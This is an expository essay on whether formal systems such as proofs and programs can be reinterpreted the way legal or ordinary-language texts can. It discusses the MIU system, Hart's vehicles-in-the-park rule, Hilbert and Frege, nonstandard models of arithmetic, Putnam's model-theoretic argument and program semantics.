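# Formal and interpretive domains: whether mathematics and code can be reinterpreted

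## What is the difference between a formal domain and an interpretive one?

In a formal domain, explicit rules determine which steps are allowed, and anyone who knows the rules can check a step by looking at it. Axiomatic mathematics and computer programming are the main examples. In an interpretive domain, such as law or most everyday conversation, people have to work out what a text means before they can apply it, and competent readers may disagree even when they have all the facts.

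Judges, theologians and philosophers often engage in philosophical reinterpretation: they argue that a text means something other than what readers took it to mean, with no agreed procedure for settling the argument. The claim at issue is that proofs and programs, unlike constitutions and promises, are not open to this because their rules leave no room for such an argument. This matters now that AI models write proofs and programs, because if the claim holds, people could rely on the work without first deciding whether to trust the model that wrote it.

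### A formal system with three symbols

A formal system is a set of symbols, axioms and rules such that a person or a machine can check every step by looking at the symbols alone. Take the symbols M, I and U. The only axiom, or starting string, is MI. There are two rules:

- Doubling: from M followed by any string, one may write M followed by that string twice.
- Replacement: one may replace three consecutive I's, anywhere in a string, with a single U.

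A derivation is a finite sequence of steps, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier steps. This one ends in MUI:

1. MI (axiom)
2. MII (doubling, from line 1)
3. MIIII (doubling, from line 2)
4. MUI (replacement of the first three I's in line 3)

A reader checks a formal proof by comparing each line with the rule beside it. The reader does not need to know what the letters stand for, and in fact they stand for nothing.

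No derivation ends in MU, because MU has zero I's, zero is a multiple of 3, and the number of I's in a derived string is never a multiple of 3. The axiom has one I. Doubling turns *n* I's into 2*n*, and replacement turns *n* into *n* − 3. In both cases the result is a multiple of 3 only if *n* already was, so a count that starts at 1 never reaches a multiple of 3. This argument is about the system rather than a derivation in it, and it uses arithmetic that the system does not contain.

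The example is a cut-down version of MIU, a puzzle with four rules from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). The other two rules add a U after a final I and delete a pair of U's, so they don't change the number of I's and the argument still works. In *MIU formal system*, Marasingha (2020) announced a version of the full puzzle in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing statements and proofs that a machine can check. A proof assistant's kernel is the small part that checks every proof and on which the rest depends. The Lean community's *Decision procedure*, a file in Lean's archive, contains the counting argument in machine-checkable form.

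The project also produced a test for whether any given string is derivable. According to the Lean community's *An MIU Decision Procedure in Lean*, a string is derivable exactly when it starts with M, contains no other M, and has a number of I's that leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Most interesting formal systems have no test this convenient. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) notes that a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church rules out a single method that would prove or disprove every property of every formal system. But every formal system has a mechanical way to check a derivation once someone has produced it.

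### Why opponents agree about a move

The philosopher John Haugeland's *Semantic Engines* (1981) helps explain why such checking leaves so little room for argument. It describes a formal system as a game defined by its tokens, starting position and legal moves. In peg solitaire, for example, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg in between. The game is self-contained, because the weather, the economy and the colour of the pegs make no difference to which moves are legal. It is perfectly definite, since a peg is either in a hole or not. It is also finitely checkable, because the legality of any move depends on a finite number of things. Politics and courtship, which people sometimes call games, are not self-contained, since almost anything could turn out to matter in them.

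Haugeland could rebuild peg solitaire with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets because so little of the physical game matters. In his version, a player moves dominoes between the baskets three at a time. It looks like a different game, but each domino corresponds to a hole in the solitaire board, and each legal move corresponds to a legal jump. Haugeland held that most mathematical and logical systems are formal in exactly the same sense as chess.

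Suppose a Platonist, who believes that mathematics describes objects that exist independently of anyone's mind, and a formalist, who believes that it is a practice of manipulating symbols, both check line 4 of the derivation above. Their disagreement about what mathematics is doesn't affect whether line 4 is legal, which depends only on whether line 3 contains three I's in a row and line 4 replaces them with a U. If they give different answers, one of them has miscounted, and a third person can find the error.

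They agree only about what the rules permit, and either of them may still think the rules are bad. Constructivist mathematicians, for instance, reject some patterns of inference that classical mathematicians use, yet they can say which steps the classical rules allow. The example also assumes that both people apply "replace three I's" in the same way to strings they have never seen, an assumption that sceptics about rules challenge.

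### Vehicles in the park

The standard example of a rule in ordinary language is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart observed that the rule plainly excludes a car, then asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and, around it, a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, the facts do not determine the answer, and somebody must take responsibility for deciding.

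Hart added that logical deduction cannot settle these cases. The inference is as valid as any in mathematics: no vehicles may enter, roller skates are vehicles, therefore no roller skates may enter. The difficulty is entirely in the second premise, because examining the word "vehicle" will neither establish nor refute it.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous exchange, thought Hart had conceded too little. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller doubted that the rule excluded it, or even that it counted as a vehicle for the purposes of the rule. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck challenges the core rather than the penumbra, because Fuller thought nobody can ever tell whether a rule applies without understanding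 what the rule is for.

The contrast with formal systems holds whether Hart or Fuller was right, though it is starker if Fuller was. But it is easy to exaggerate. Hart thought the legal realists he was writing against had spent too long on difficult appeal cases and so underestimated how often the law gives a plain answer. On an ordinary day, nobody at the park gate argues about the word "vehicle". Courts also end disputes, but they do so by authority, and a losing party who still thinks the judge misread the rule has not necessarily made the kind of mistake that someone makes by miscounting the I's.

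Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had belonged to the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that a better definition cannot fix the problem for most words that describe the world. These words have open texture: unforeseen cases can arise that their past use does not decide. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) gives a more exact definition. A predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the predicate applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. The way English speakers have used the word "cat" so far does not determine whether this would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

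Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, to use Shapiro and Roberts's figure. Open texture can't be fixed this way, because nobody knows beforehand where the gap in a word's meaning will appear. Shapiro and Roberts take the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word seemed precise until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to raise the child. Speakers can stretch the old word or coin new ones such as "gestational mother". Either way, they are making a decision about the language, and some open texture may remain.

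The park rule is a less clear case of open texture in Waismann's sense than the textbooks suggest. Hart borrowed the phrase in 1961, and *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that he was describing something closer to ordinary vagueness in law. The rule can illustrate both vagueness and open texture. A drafter in 1958 knew about roller skates and could have listed them, but could not have listed the hoverboards and Segways that Ogleznev (2022) discusses in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*.

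Some philosophers deny that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", have open texture, arguing that they refer to whatever underlying structure science discovers. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges. The objection also has little bearing on "vehicle" or most of the words in statutes and contracts, which do not name natural kinds.

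Waismann made an exception for logic and mathematics, writing in a 1946 passage that Ogleznev quotes that open texture is "absent in logical and mathematical concepts". Ogleznev illustrates the exception with the natural numbers, which a definition generates one after another from a starting point. Nobody can test every even number to see whether it is the sum of two primes, but this limit on checking does not mean that a number might turn up that is neither even nor odd. Waismann was clearly right about the three-symbol system, since its rules already cover every string that anyone could write with M, I and U.

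Mathematics as people usually write it, including a proof in a journal, is only partly formal. *Mathematics as Language*, an essay from a 1996 collection on the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, points out that most of an average mathematical article is plain prose, and that the symbols depend on the prose around them. It gives the example of the letter epsilon, which means membership in set theory and a very small quantity in calculus. When a journal proof is written out in Lean, the whole text is formal.

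### Two senses of "interpretation"

Logicians and lawyers use the word "interpretation" for different activities, which causes trouble here. For a logician, an interpretation assigns meanings to symbols by specifying which objects and relations they stand for. Haugeland shows how free this choice is with a machine that prints strings of arithmetical signs in a scrambled order, such as "= 5 = 1 ÷". Read in the usual way, this string is gibberish. Under one reassignment of the fifteen signs it means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which is false, and under another it means 1 + 1 = 2. There are more than a trillion such reassignments, and the machine prints the same strings under all of them.

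In mathematics there is also a good test for preferring one assignment to another, namely whether it makes the results true. If the axioms are true under an assignment, and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, then every derivable string is true as well. This is how a purely mechanical game can yield knowledge about something outside it. (A collection of objects and relations that makes the axioms true is a structure, and the same axioms may have several.)

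Interpreting a statute or a remark is different from interpreting a formal system. A new reading of the park rule can change who gets a fine, whereas assigning new meanings to a formal system's symbols changes none of its derivations. For conversation, Haugeland could offer only the looser criterion that the words should "make sense", and he doubted that this could be defined precisely. A sensible reading has to take account of what the speaker was asked and whether the reply is relevant. It also has to respect what the philosopher J. L. Austin called felicity conditions, the background facts that a speech act needs in order to succeed. For example, someone who promises what nobody could do has not made a proper promise, however clear the sentence. These considerations lie outside the words, and there is no finite list of them.

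### The claim, and four things to dispute

In its strongest form, the claim is that once people have agreed on the symbols, axioms and rules, no argument about meaning can make an illegal step legal or change what a program computes. The author's motives and beliefs make no difference either. An instruction that erases a file erases it whether the programmer was careless, malicious or trying to help.

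Promises are different, which makes the claim attractive for AI. Suppose an AI model writes, "This program never deletes a user's files." Whether a reader can rely on that sentence depends on whether the model had grounds for it, whether it was being deceptive, and what it counted as deleting. If the model also supplies a proof about the program, the reader can check the proof without judging the model's character. Abramson and Pike write that verification can yield "absolute certainty of safety", relative to a specification (a formal statement of what the program must do, against which it can be proved correct) and under assumptions about the environment.

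Those two qualifications matter because people can dispute more than a formal text's derivation. Suppose an AI model has written the control program for an automatic gate at Hart's park, together with a proof that the gate stays shut for anything that has an engine and weighs more than 200 kilograms. People could separately dispute the derivation, the subject matter, the execution and the intent.

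A dispute over derivation is about whether a proof follows by the rules. The claim that formal domains resist reinterpretation is strongest here, because the kernel of a proof assistant can check each step, and the result doesn't depend on what the person running the check thinks of mathematics or the AI model.

A dispute over subject matter is about what the symbols refer to. The derivation does not determine whether the letter *w* in the proof is a weight in kilograms or in pounds, or whether the numeral 200 names an abstract object. Disagreement among philosophers about the abstract object does not affect the gate, but disagreement among engineers about the unit could.

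A dispute over execution is about whether the machine follows the rules. Abramson and Pike point out that a proof about a program typically assumes that nothing destroys the computer, that no hardware fault changes what the instructions do, and that nothing stops the program halfway. These are claims about a physical object, and people check them by testing and inspecting it.

A dispute over intent is about whether the formal text captures what somebody wanted. Abramson and Pike give the example of an apparently simple requirement that a device multiply two numbers. The person who asked for this may never have considered what the device should return if the result is too large to store, or what should happen if one of the numbers changes during the calculation. Abramson and Pike suggest that the very idea of "right" requirements may be incoherent, since users' needs change. In the park example,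 the council ordered the gate because it wanted a quiet place to walk. The proof will still be correct when the gate keeps out an ambulance, or Fuller's truck on the day the patriots come to put it on its pedestal.

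## Do axioms fix what mathematical words mean?

The letter *w* in the gate proof could stand for a weight in kilograms or in pounds without changing the derivation. At the end of the nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege and David Hilbert, two founders of modern logic, disagreed about whether the words "point" and "line" can also be reinterpreted. Hilbert thought the axioms of geometry give these words all the meaning they need. Frege thought people have to know what the words mean before they can state an axiom.

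### Points, lines and beer mugs

In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), Hilbert wanted to prove that his axioms were consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) explains that he did this by giving the words new meanings. He let "point" stand for a pair of real numbers, "line" for a ratio of real numbers, and "lies on" for an algebraic relation between them. With these meanings, the axioms of geometry become theorems about real numbers. Any contradiction that followed from the axioms would then also follow in the theory of real numbers, because what follows from the axioms does not depend on what "point" means. So geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is.

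He used the same method to show that an axiom was independent, meaning that it does not follow from the others. For this he needed an assignment that made the other axioms true and that one false.

Frege objected in letters, and Hilbert replied in December 1899 that a theory is only a "scaffolding" of concepts. The points in his geometry could be any system of things, such as "love, law, chimney-sweep", as long as the axioms were true of them. He reputedly also said that tables, chairs and beer mugs could replace points, lines and planes.

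When axioms are used to fix what words mean, philosophers call it implicit definition. An explicit definition gives the meaning of a word in other words, as when "even" means "divisible by two". An implicit definition is a set of sentences containing the new words, which may stand for anything that makes the sentences true. For example, two simple axioms are that there are at least two points and that every point lies on at least two lines. If "point" means "councillor", "line" means "committee" and "lies on" means "sits on", then any town council with at least two councillors, each of whom sits on at least two committees, makes both axioms true.

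Frege held that mathematics consists of thoughts, his term for the propositions that sentences express. A French and a German geometer study the same subject because their sentences express the same thoughts. A thought has a definite subject matter and is either true or false, so nobody can give it a new meaning. For Frege, an axiom of geometry was a true thought about points and lines. On this view, Hilbert changed the subject when he replaced points with pairs of numbers, and showing that some thoughts about numbers were consistent did not show that the thoughts about points were consistent.

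The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". They are consistent by Hilbert's test because both are true if "Jones" stands for 7, "had a nightmare" for being prime, and "had a dream" for being greater than 12. But the thoughts they express are inconsistent, because a nightmare is a kind of dream. Frege suspected that geometrical concepts might have hidden connections of this kind, though none of his work on the question survives.

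Logicians now use "consistent" roughly as Hilbert did, but according to the encyclopedia, they sidestepped Frege's objections without answering them. The disagreement continues. Waxman, in *Rescuing Implicit Definition from Abstractionism*, defends the view that the axioms of mathematical theories are implicit definitions. Arana (2022), in *Meaning and interpretation in mathematics*, gives a reason to side with Frege. A translation from geometry into algebra can turn every geometrical theorem into an algebraic one, but some mathematicians still look for "pure" proofs, which use only ideas belonging to the subject of the theorem. Their search would make no sense if a geometrical statement meant the same as its algebraic translation.

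Frege and Hilbert did not disagree about derivations. Frege had published a formal system in 1879, and in 1899 his logic was more formal than Hilbert's. He thought people analyze meanings before a proof, when they choose which sentences to write down. After that, only the form of the sentences determines what can be derived from them.

### A number larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on

Hilbert's substitutions replace the objects and keep the relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be matched one to one so that the same relations hold among the partners. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, point out that it is easy to make an isomorphic copy by replacing each object with a different one and carrying the relations over. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew attention to a case in arithmetic, where set theorists have two standard ways of treating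 numbers as sets, and the number 2 is a different set in each. Arithmetic is the same either way, so most mathematicians don't mind which they use.

Mathematicians therefore expect axioms to fix at most an arrangement. They value the axioms of group theory because these apply to many different arrangements. Arithmetic, however, is supposed to describe just one, the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The usual axioms, due to Giuseppe Peano, do not achieve this in first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over numbers but not over sets of numbers. In Peano's axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication follow the usual rules. There is also an induction axiom for each property that a formula can express: if 0 has the property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. All of this is true of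 the ordinary numbers, but it is also true of a structure with extra numbers in it, which logicians call nonstandard:

1. Add a new constant *c* to the language, along with the new axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on without end.
2. Choose any finite batch of the old and new axioms. It contains only finitely many of the new ones, so there is a largest numeral among them, say 1,000. The ordinary numbers make the whole batch true if *c* is 1,001.
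3. The compactness theorem covers any set of first-order sentences. If every finite batch of them has a structure that makes it true, then some structure makes all of them true together.
4. So there is a structure that satisfies all of Peano's axioms and contains an object *c* larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number.

The compactness theorem holds because derivations are finite. Kurt Gödel proved that if no structure makes all the sentences in a first-order set true, then a contradiction can be derived from them. The derivation uses only finitely many of the sentences, so no structure makes all of those true either.

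Every theorem of arithmetic is true of *c*. For example, *c* is even or odd, because every number is. Every number except 0 has a predecessor, so there is a *c* − 1, a *c* − 2 and so on, and this descent never reaches 0. The induction axioms do not exclude *c*, because no first-order formula of arithmetic expresses the property of being reachable from 0 in finitely many steps. Even if someone started with every true first-order sentence about the ordinary numbers as axioms, the same four steps would produce a *c*.

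### Skolem's paradox

First-order axioms also fail to fix how many objects there are. A set is countable if its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on in a single list, even an endless one. The even numbers are countable. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are not, because every such list leaves some of them out. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, as Button and Walsh state it, if a countable set of first-order axioms is true in one infinite structure, it is true in structures of every infinite size.

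This leads to a puzzle about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. Cantor's theorem that uncountable sets exist follows from ZFC. But if any structure satisfies ZFC, then a countable one does. How can a structure with only countably many objects satisfy the statement that an uncountable set exists?

Thoralf Skolem raised the puzzle in 1922 and also solved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Skolem's Paradox* treats it as a confusion between two senses of a sentence. A set is uncountable if there is no way of pairing its members with 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a countable structure, "there is no way" means only that no object in the structure is such a pairing. A pairing exists outside the structure. Similarly, under one of the axioms every set has a set of all its subsets, but in the countable structure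 this set contains only the subsets that are in the structure.

Skolem concluded that notions such as "uncountable" are relative to a structure. This is not true of every notion, since a first-order formula can express "has seventeen members" correctly in every structure. Skolem's conclusion also depends on treating the first-order axioms as the only source of meaning for the word "set". A mathematician who already understands "all sets" can accept the theorem and reply that the countable structure leaves out most sets.

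### Dedekind's proof that there is only one arithmetic

In 1888, Richard Dedekind proved that a stronger version of the axioms does fix the arrangement of the numbers. This version is second-order, meaning that "every" can also range over sets of numbers. A single induction axiom then covers all sets. If a set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, it contains every number.

Suppose two structures satisfy these axioms, with zeros 0 and 0′. Consider every relation that pairs 0 with 0′ and, whenever it pairs *x* with *y*, also pairs the successor of *x* with the successor of *y*. Let F consist of the pairs that belong to all these relations. Väänänen (2026) sketches this construction in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, and the rest of the proof shows that F matches the two structures one to one.

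The number 0 has the partner 0′. Suppose it had a second partner, *y*. Deleting the pair of 0 and *y* from F would leave a relation that still met both conditions, because 0 is not the successor of anything. But F contains only pairs that belong to every such relation, so it could not have contained this one. A similar argument shows that if *x* has exactly one partner, so does its successor. The set of numbers with exactly one partner therefore contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every number. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the structures are isomorphic. Logicians call axioms categorical when all the structures that satisfy them are isomorphic.

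The proof rules out *c*. In the nonstandard structure, the ordinary numbers form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. By second-order induction, that set must contain everything in the structure, but it does not contain *c*.

One drawback of second-order logic is that, unlike first-order logic, it has no complete system of axioms and rules. Väänänen recounts that Gödel pointed this out in 1930. People can still write second-order derivations and check them mechanically, but no system for doing so will yield everything that follows from the axioms.

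The proof also depends on "every set of numbers" literally meaning every set. The logician Leon Henkin described a way of reading second-order sentences in which "every set" covers only a limited collection of sets, and on that reading nonstandard structures also satisfy the axioms. So Dedekind's theorem fixes what the numbers are only for someone who has already fixed what counts as a set of numbers. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) argues that this is circular, because the argument for a unique arithmetic relies on the uniqueness of something much more complex.

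### Putnam's argument

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) used these results to make an argument about language in general. Philosophers call it the model-theoretic argument, after model theory, the branch of logic that studies structures.

Putnam asked what could make one structure the intended one. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, some countable structure fits all the theory people accept, including their axioms, and every observation they could make. If the intended structure of set theory is uncountable, theory and observation do not single it out. A Platonist may answer that the mind grasps the right structure directly, but Putnam thought this explained nothing, and asked what neural process could count as perceiving a mathematical object.

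A second version of the argument applies to ordinary words. Suppose there are exactly as many cats as cherries. We can then pair each cat with a cherry, reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries, and adjust the meaning of every other word to compensate. Every sentence that was true is still true.

The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that a causal account of reference is "just adding more theory", since someone can reassign the word "causes" too. Critics such as the philosopher David Lewis objected that if causation does connect words with things, reassigning the word "causes" only misdescribes the connection without changing it. This objection assumes that causation connects words with things whether or not anyone has a theory of it. That is plausible for cats but not much help with numbers, which don't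 cause anything.

Many philosophers appeal to a stronger logic to fix what number words mean. *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026) notes that many logics less expressive than full second-order logic are enough to make arithmetic categorical. Button and Walsh examined a list of proposals and found that each relies on a notion close to the one in question.

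| Way of excluding nonstandard numbers | What a person must already understand |
|---|---|
| Use full second-order logic | "All" sets of numbers |
| Add "there are finitely many" to the logic | "Finite" |
| Add "there are exactly as many of these as of those" | Sameness of size, including for infinite collections |
| Allow the infinitely long sentence "everything is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on" | "And so on" |
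| Require that addition and multiplication be computable | "Computable" |

The proposal in the last row relies on Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 theorem that no computer program could carry out addition or multiplication in a countable nonstandard structure. This may be the most appealing proposal, since people learn to add by learning a procedure. But the usual definition of a computation requires it to end after finitely many steps, so this proposal raises the question about "finite" again.

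Another reply is that the sceptic's argument relies on the very notion it questions. Formulas of first-order logic have finite length, so stating the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem requires the notion of a finite number. A sceptic who uses the theorem to doubt that notion, in Button and Walsh's phrase, "saws off the branch on which she sits". This reply assumes that the sceptic accepts the theorem. She could instead assume the theorem for the sake of argument, because her opponent accepts it, and use it to show that the opponent's position defeats itself. Even if the reply succeeds, it does not explain how people came to understand "finite".

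Putnam also argued that no evidence could refute a proposed axiom that every set is constructible, meaning that a certain step-by-step procedure defines it. The philosopher Timothy Bays showed that the theorem Putnam needed for this argument is not provable in ZFC. Button agrees in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that this is a serious problem, but shows that Putnam's other arguments, from countable structures and from swapping objects, need only very weak mathematics, which Putnam's opponents already accept.

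### Kurt and Michael compare numbers

In recent decades, philosophers have turned to a version of Dedekind's theorem that does not mention structures or truth. Charles Parsons imagined two people, Kurt and Michael, who have each learned arithmetic with their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". Each adds the other's words to his own language. From both sets of axioms together, either of them can then prove that some relation matches Kurt's numbers with Michael's, zero with zero and successor with successor.

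Logicians call this internal categoricity. Its proof is a derivation in second-order logic, so a proof assistant could check it without anyone having to decide what "every set" ranges over. The result implies that if Kurt and Michael disagree about a sentence of arithmetic, only one of them can be right.

The result requires Kurt and Michael each to accept induction for properties stated in the other's words, and philosophers have questioned whether Kurt is entitled to assume that Michael does. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) objects that the match exists only in a language that already combines the two systems. Someone who thinks there are several equally good arithmetics can refuse to combine them.

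Internal categoricity does not answer Putnam either. Maddy and Väänänen stress in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) that the theorem contains no semantic notions, so it cannot by itself connect words with a unique structure. Button and Walsh conclude that the theorem can show that Kurt and Michael share a practice, but not that they are talking about the same objects. A shared practice is enough for most purposes, including checking each other's proofs.

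Putnam's own solution was to reject the assumption behind the problem, that people first have a fully working language and then look for a structure to attach to it. He thought that understanding a mathematical sentence means knowing what would count as proving it. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he wrote. His solution assumes that understanding is nothing more than use, and Putnam accepted that it meant giving up the idea of a mathematical reality wholly independent of how people describe it.

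### What stays the same under every assignment

None of these arguments removes a theorem from arithmetic or set theory, because by the soundness theorem for first-order logic, a sentence derivable from some axioms is true in every structure that makes those axioms true. For example, the rule that allows one to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B" preserves truth whatever A and B are about. The other rules also preserve truth, so if the axioms are true, the last line of the derivation is true.

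The two axioms about points are that there are at least two points and that each lies on at least two lines. It follows that there are at least two lines. If we read the axioms as being about a council, with committees in place of lines, the same derivation proves that the council has at least two committees. Reassignment works because it doesn't change the derivation. Hilbert's consistency proofs depend on this fact, and mathematicians have used reassignment as a tool for more than a century.

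Reassigning meanings therefore changes what a theorem is about, but not whether it is a theorem. If the scale at the park gate reports pounds, the gate proof is still a proof, but it shows that the gate stays shut for anything that has an engine and weighs more than 200 pounds, including a 100-kilogram scooter that the council meant to let in.

Soundness guarantees the truth of a theorem only under assignments that make the axioms true, so anyone who relies on a proof has to check that the axioms hold of the thing they care about. The guarantee also assumes that the logical words keep fixed meanings. If someone reassigns "not" or "every", the axioms may be true and the theorem false, even though the derivation still follows the rules.

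Putnam's argument might seem to threaten derivations too, because a derivation is a finite sequence, and if axioms cannot fix what the numbers are, perhaps they cannot fix what "finite" means either. Gödel's work shows that this worry has some substance. If Peano's axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when someone adds the false sentence "there is a derivation of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms". The enlarged set of axioms has a structure in which some object plays the part of this derivation. But that object is a nonstandard number like *c*, and nobody could write out the derivation it supposedly encodes or give it to a kernel to check.

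So a derivation that someone has actually written down is safe from this kind of doubt, including the four-line derivation of MUI. The doubt applies to some claims that no derivation of a certain kind exists, because they are about all possible derivations. Even there, a proof helps. The counting argument about MU uses only elementary arithmetic, so its conclusion holds in nonstandard structures as well. (Whether two people mean the same thing by a rule such as "replace three I's" is a different doubt, which Saul Kripke made famous.)

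### Who chooses the axioms?

A critic can accept all this and answer that philosophers can still argue about which axioms and rules of logic to choose. Mathematicians, for example, have argued for more than a century about the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any statement, either it or its negation is true.

A short proof shows that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* to the power *b* is rational. The number √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, then *a* and *b* can both be √2. If it is irrational, let *a* be that number and let *b* be √2. Then *a* to the power *b* is √2 to the power 2, which is 2. Either way, such a pair exists.

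Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, reject this proof because it does not identify the pair. Putnam explains that, for them, knowing what a statement means is being able to recognise a proof of it. Asserting "A or not A" therefore means claiming to have a method for proving one or the other, and nobody has such a method for every statement. This philosophical reinterpretation of "or" and "not" affects which theorems a mathematician will accept.

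The axiom of choice has caused similar arguments. It states that for any collection of non-empty sets, it is possible to choose one member from each, even if no rule describes the choice. It is useful across mathematics, but Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can, in principle, be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into a ball of a different size. Putnam imagined extraterrestrials with advanced mathematics who rejected the axiom, perhaps for this reason. He thought it would be wrong to say they had simply made a mistake.

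However, the two sides in these disputes agree about what is derivable in each system. Logicians have written down formal rules for intuitionistic logic, and a classical mathematician can check a derivation that uses them. An intuitionist can confirm that the proof about √2 follows the classical rules, and both can see that its appeal to two cases is not allowed under the intuitionistic ones. Intuitionists do not think that any formal system captures everything they mean by "proof", but this does not affect their judgement of whether a derivation follows a given system's rules. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including the axiom of choice if the proof used it.

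People can agree about what is derivable from axioms but disagree about what is true, as they do with the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that if ZFC is consistent, neither the hypothesis nor its negation is derivable from it. The logician Georg Kreisel argued that the hypothesis is still definitely true or definitely false, relying on a second-order theorem about sets that resembles Dedekind's theorem about numbers. The set theorist Joel Hamkins thinks that there are many universes of sets and that none is privileged. Kreisel and Hamkins agree about Gödel's and Cohen's theorems but disagree about what set theory describes.

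In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Rudolf Carnap proposed a principle of tolerance, under which people may adopt whatever logic and axioms they like, provided they state the rules clearly. "In logic, there are no morals," he wrote. He later distinguished questions within a system, which people answer using its rules, from the question of whether to adopt the system, which he considered a practical matter of how well it serves their purposes. On this view, an intuitionist and a classical mathematician have chosen different systems, and there is no fact about which choice is correct.

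Many mathematicians would not go that far. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Skolem's paradox, set theorists ask whether the axioms of ZFC are correct and debate whether to add new ones, while nobody asks this about the axioms of group theory. Gödel objected to Carnap that people who adopt rules need some reason to believe the rules will not lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so that reason has to come from elsewhere, and tolerance cannot entirely replace mathematical judgement. Putnam borrowed Henri Poincaré's remark "Convention, yes! Arbitrary, no!" to express a position in between.

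Carnap's policy still describes fairly well how people check each other's proofs. A mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice can decline to believe a theorem because its only known proof uses the axiom, without claiming to have found an invalid step.

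## What fixes the meaning of a program?

A proof remains valid even if its axioms are true of many structures. But running a program gives one particular result, so a programming language needs rules, called its semantics, that define what each program does or computes. A grammar is not enough, because it only determines which strings of symbols are legal programs.

Turner argues in *Programming Languages as Mathematical Theories* that a machine's behaviour can't determine what a program means. If a program meant whatever the machine did with it, no machine could malfunction. The instruction x := 10 should store 10 under the name x. If a machine puts 28 in y instead, we need a standard other than the machine to call this a mistake. Translating the language into a second language doesn't settle what its programs mean either, because someone then has to say what programs in the second language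 mean.

### Three descriptions of two lines

This program computes the midpoint of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*:

```
s := a + b
m := s / 2
```

Suppose that the numbers are ordinary integers of any size, and that division rounds down.

Operational semantics describes how an imaginary machine executes the program. The machine has a state, which is a table of the variables and their current values. Turner's rule for an assignment is to evaluate the expression on the right, give the variable that value, and leave the rest of the state alone. To run two instructions in sequence, the machine runs the second in the state that the first left behind. If *a* is 4, *b* is 10 and the other variables start at 0, the program runs like this:

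1. *a* + *b* evaluates to 14, so the state becomes *a* = 4, *b* = 10, *s* = 14, *m* = 0.
2. *s* / 2 evaluates to 7, so the state becomes *a* = 4, *b* = 10, *s* = 14, *m* = 7.

Turner writes these rules in the same form as rules of logic, with premises and a conclusion, so anyone can check the derivation showing that the program ends with *m* = 7.

Denotational semantics pairs each piece of program text with a mathematical object and leaves out the steps of execution. In *Meaningful Modeling*, Harel and Rumpe (2004) divide a language definition into the syntax, a domain of objects it can stand for, and a mapping M from the syntax to that domain. Their rule for addition is M(a "+" b) = M(a) + M(b). The plus sign in quotation marks is a symbol on the page, and the other is the operation of adding numbers. They concede that this looks "annoyingly obvious", but a language designer could map the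 symbol to another operation, however strange.

An instruction stands for a function from states to states. If we write a state as (*a*, *b*, *s*, *m*), the functions are:

- First line: *f*(*a*, *b*, *s*, *m*) = (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *m*)
- Second line: *g*(*a*, *b*, *s*, *m*) = (*a*, *b*, *s*, *s*/2 rounded down)
- Whole program: *g*(*f*(*a*, *b*, *s*, *m*)) = (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, (*a* + *b*)/2 rounded down)

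Two programs mean the same thing if they stand for the same function. Writing *b* + *a* in the first line would change the text but not the function. Loops need more elaborate mathematics, because a program that runs forever has no final state.

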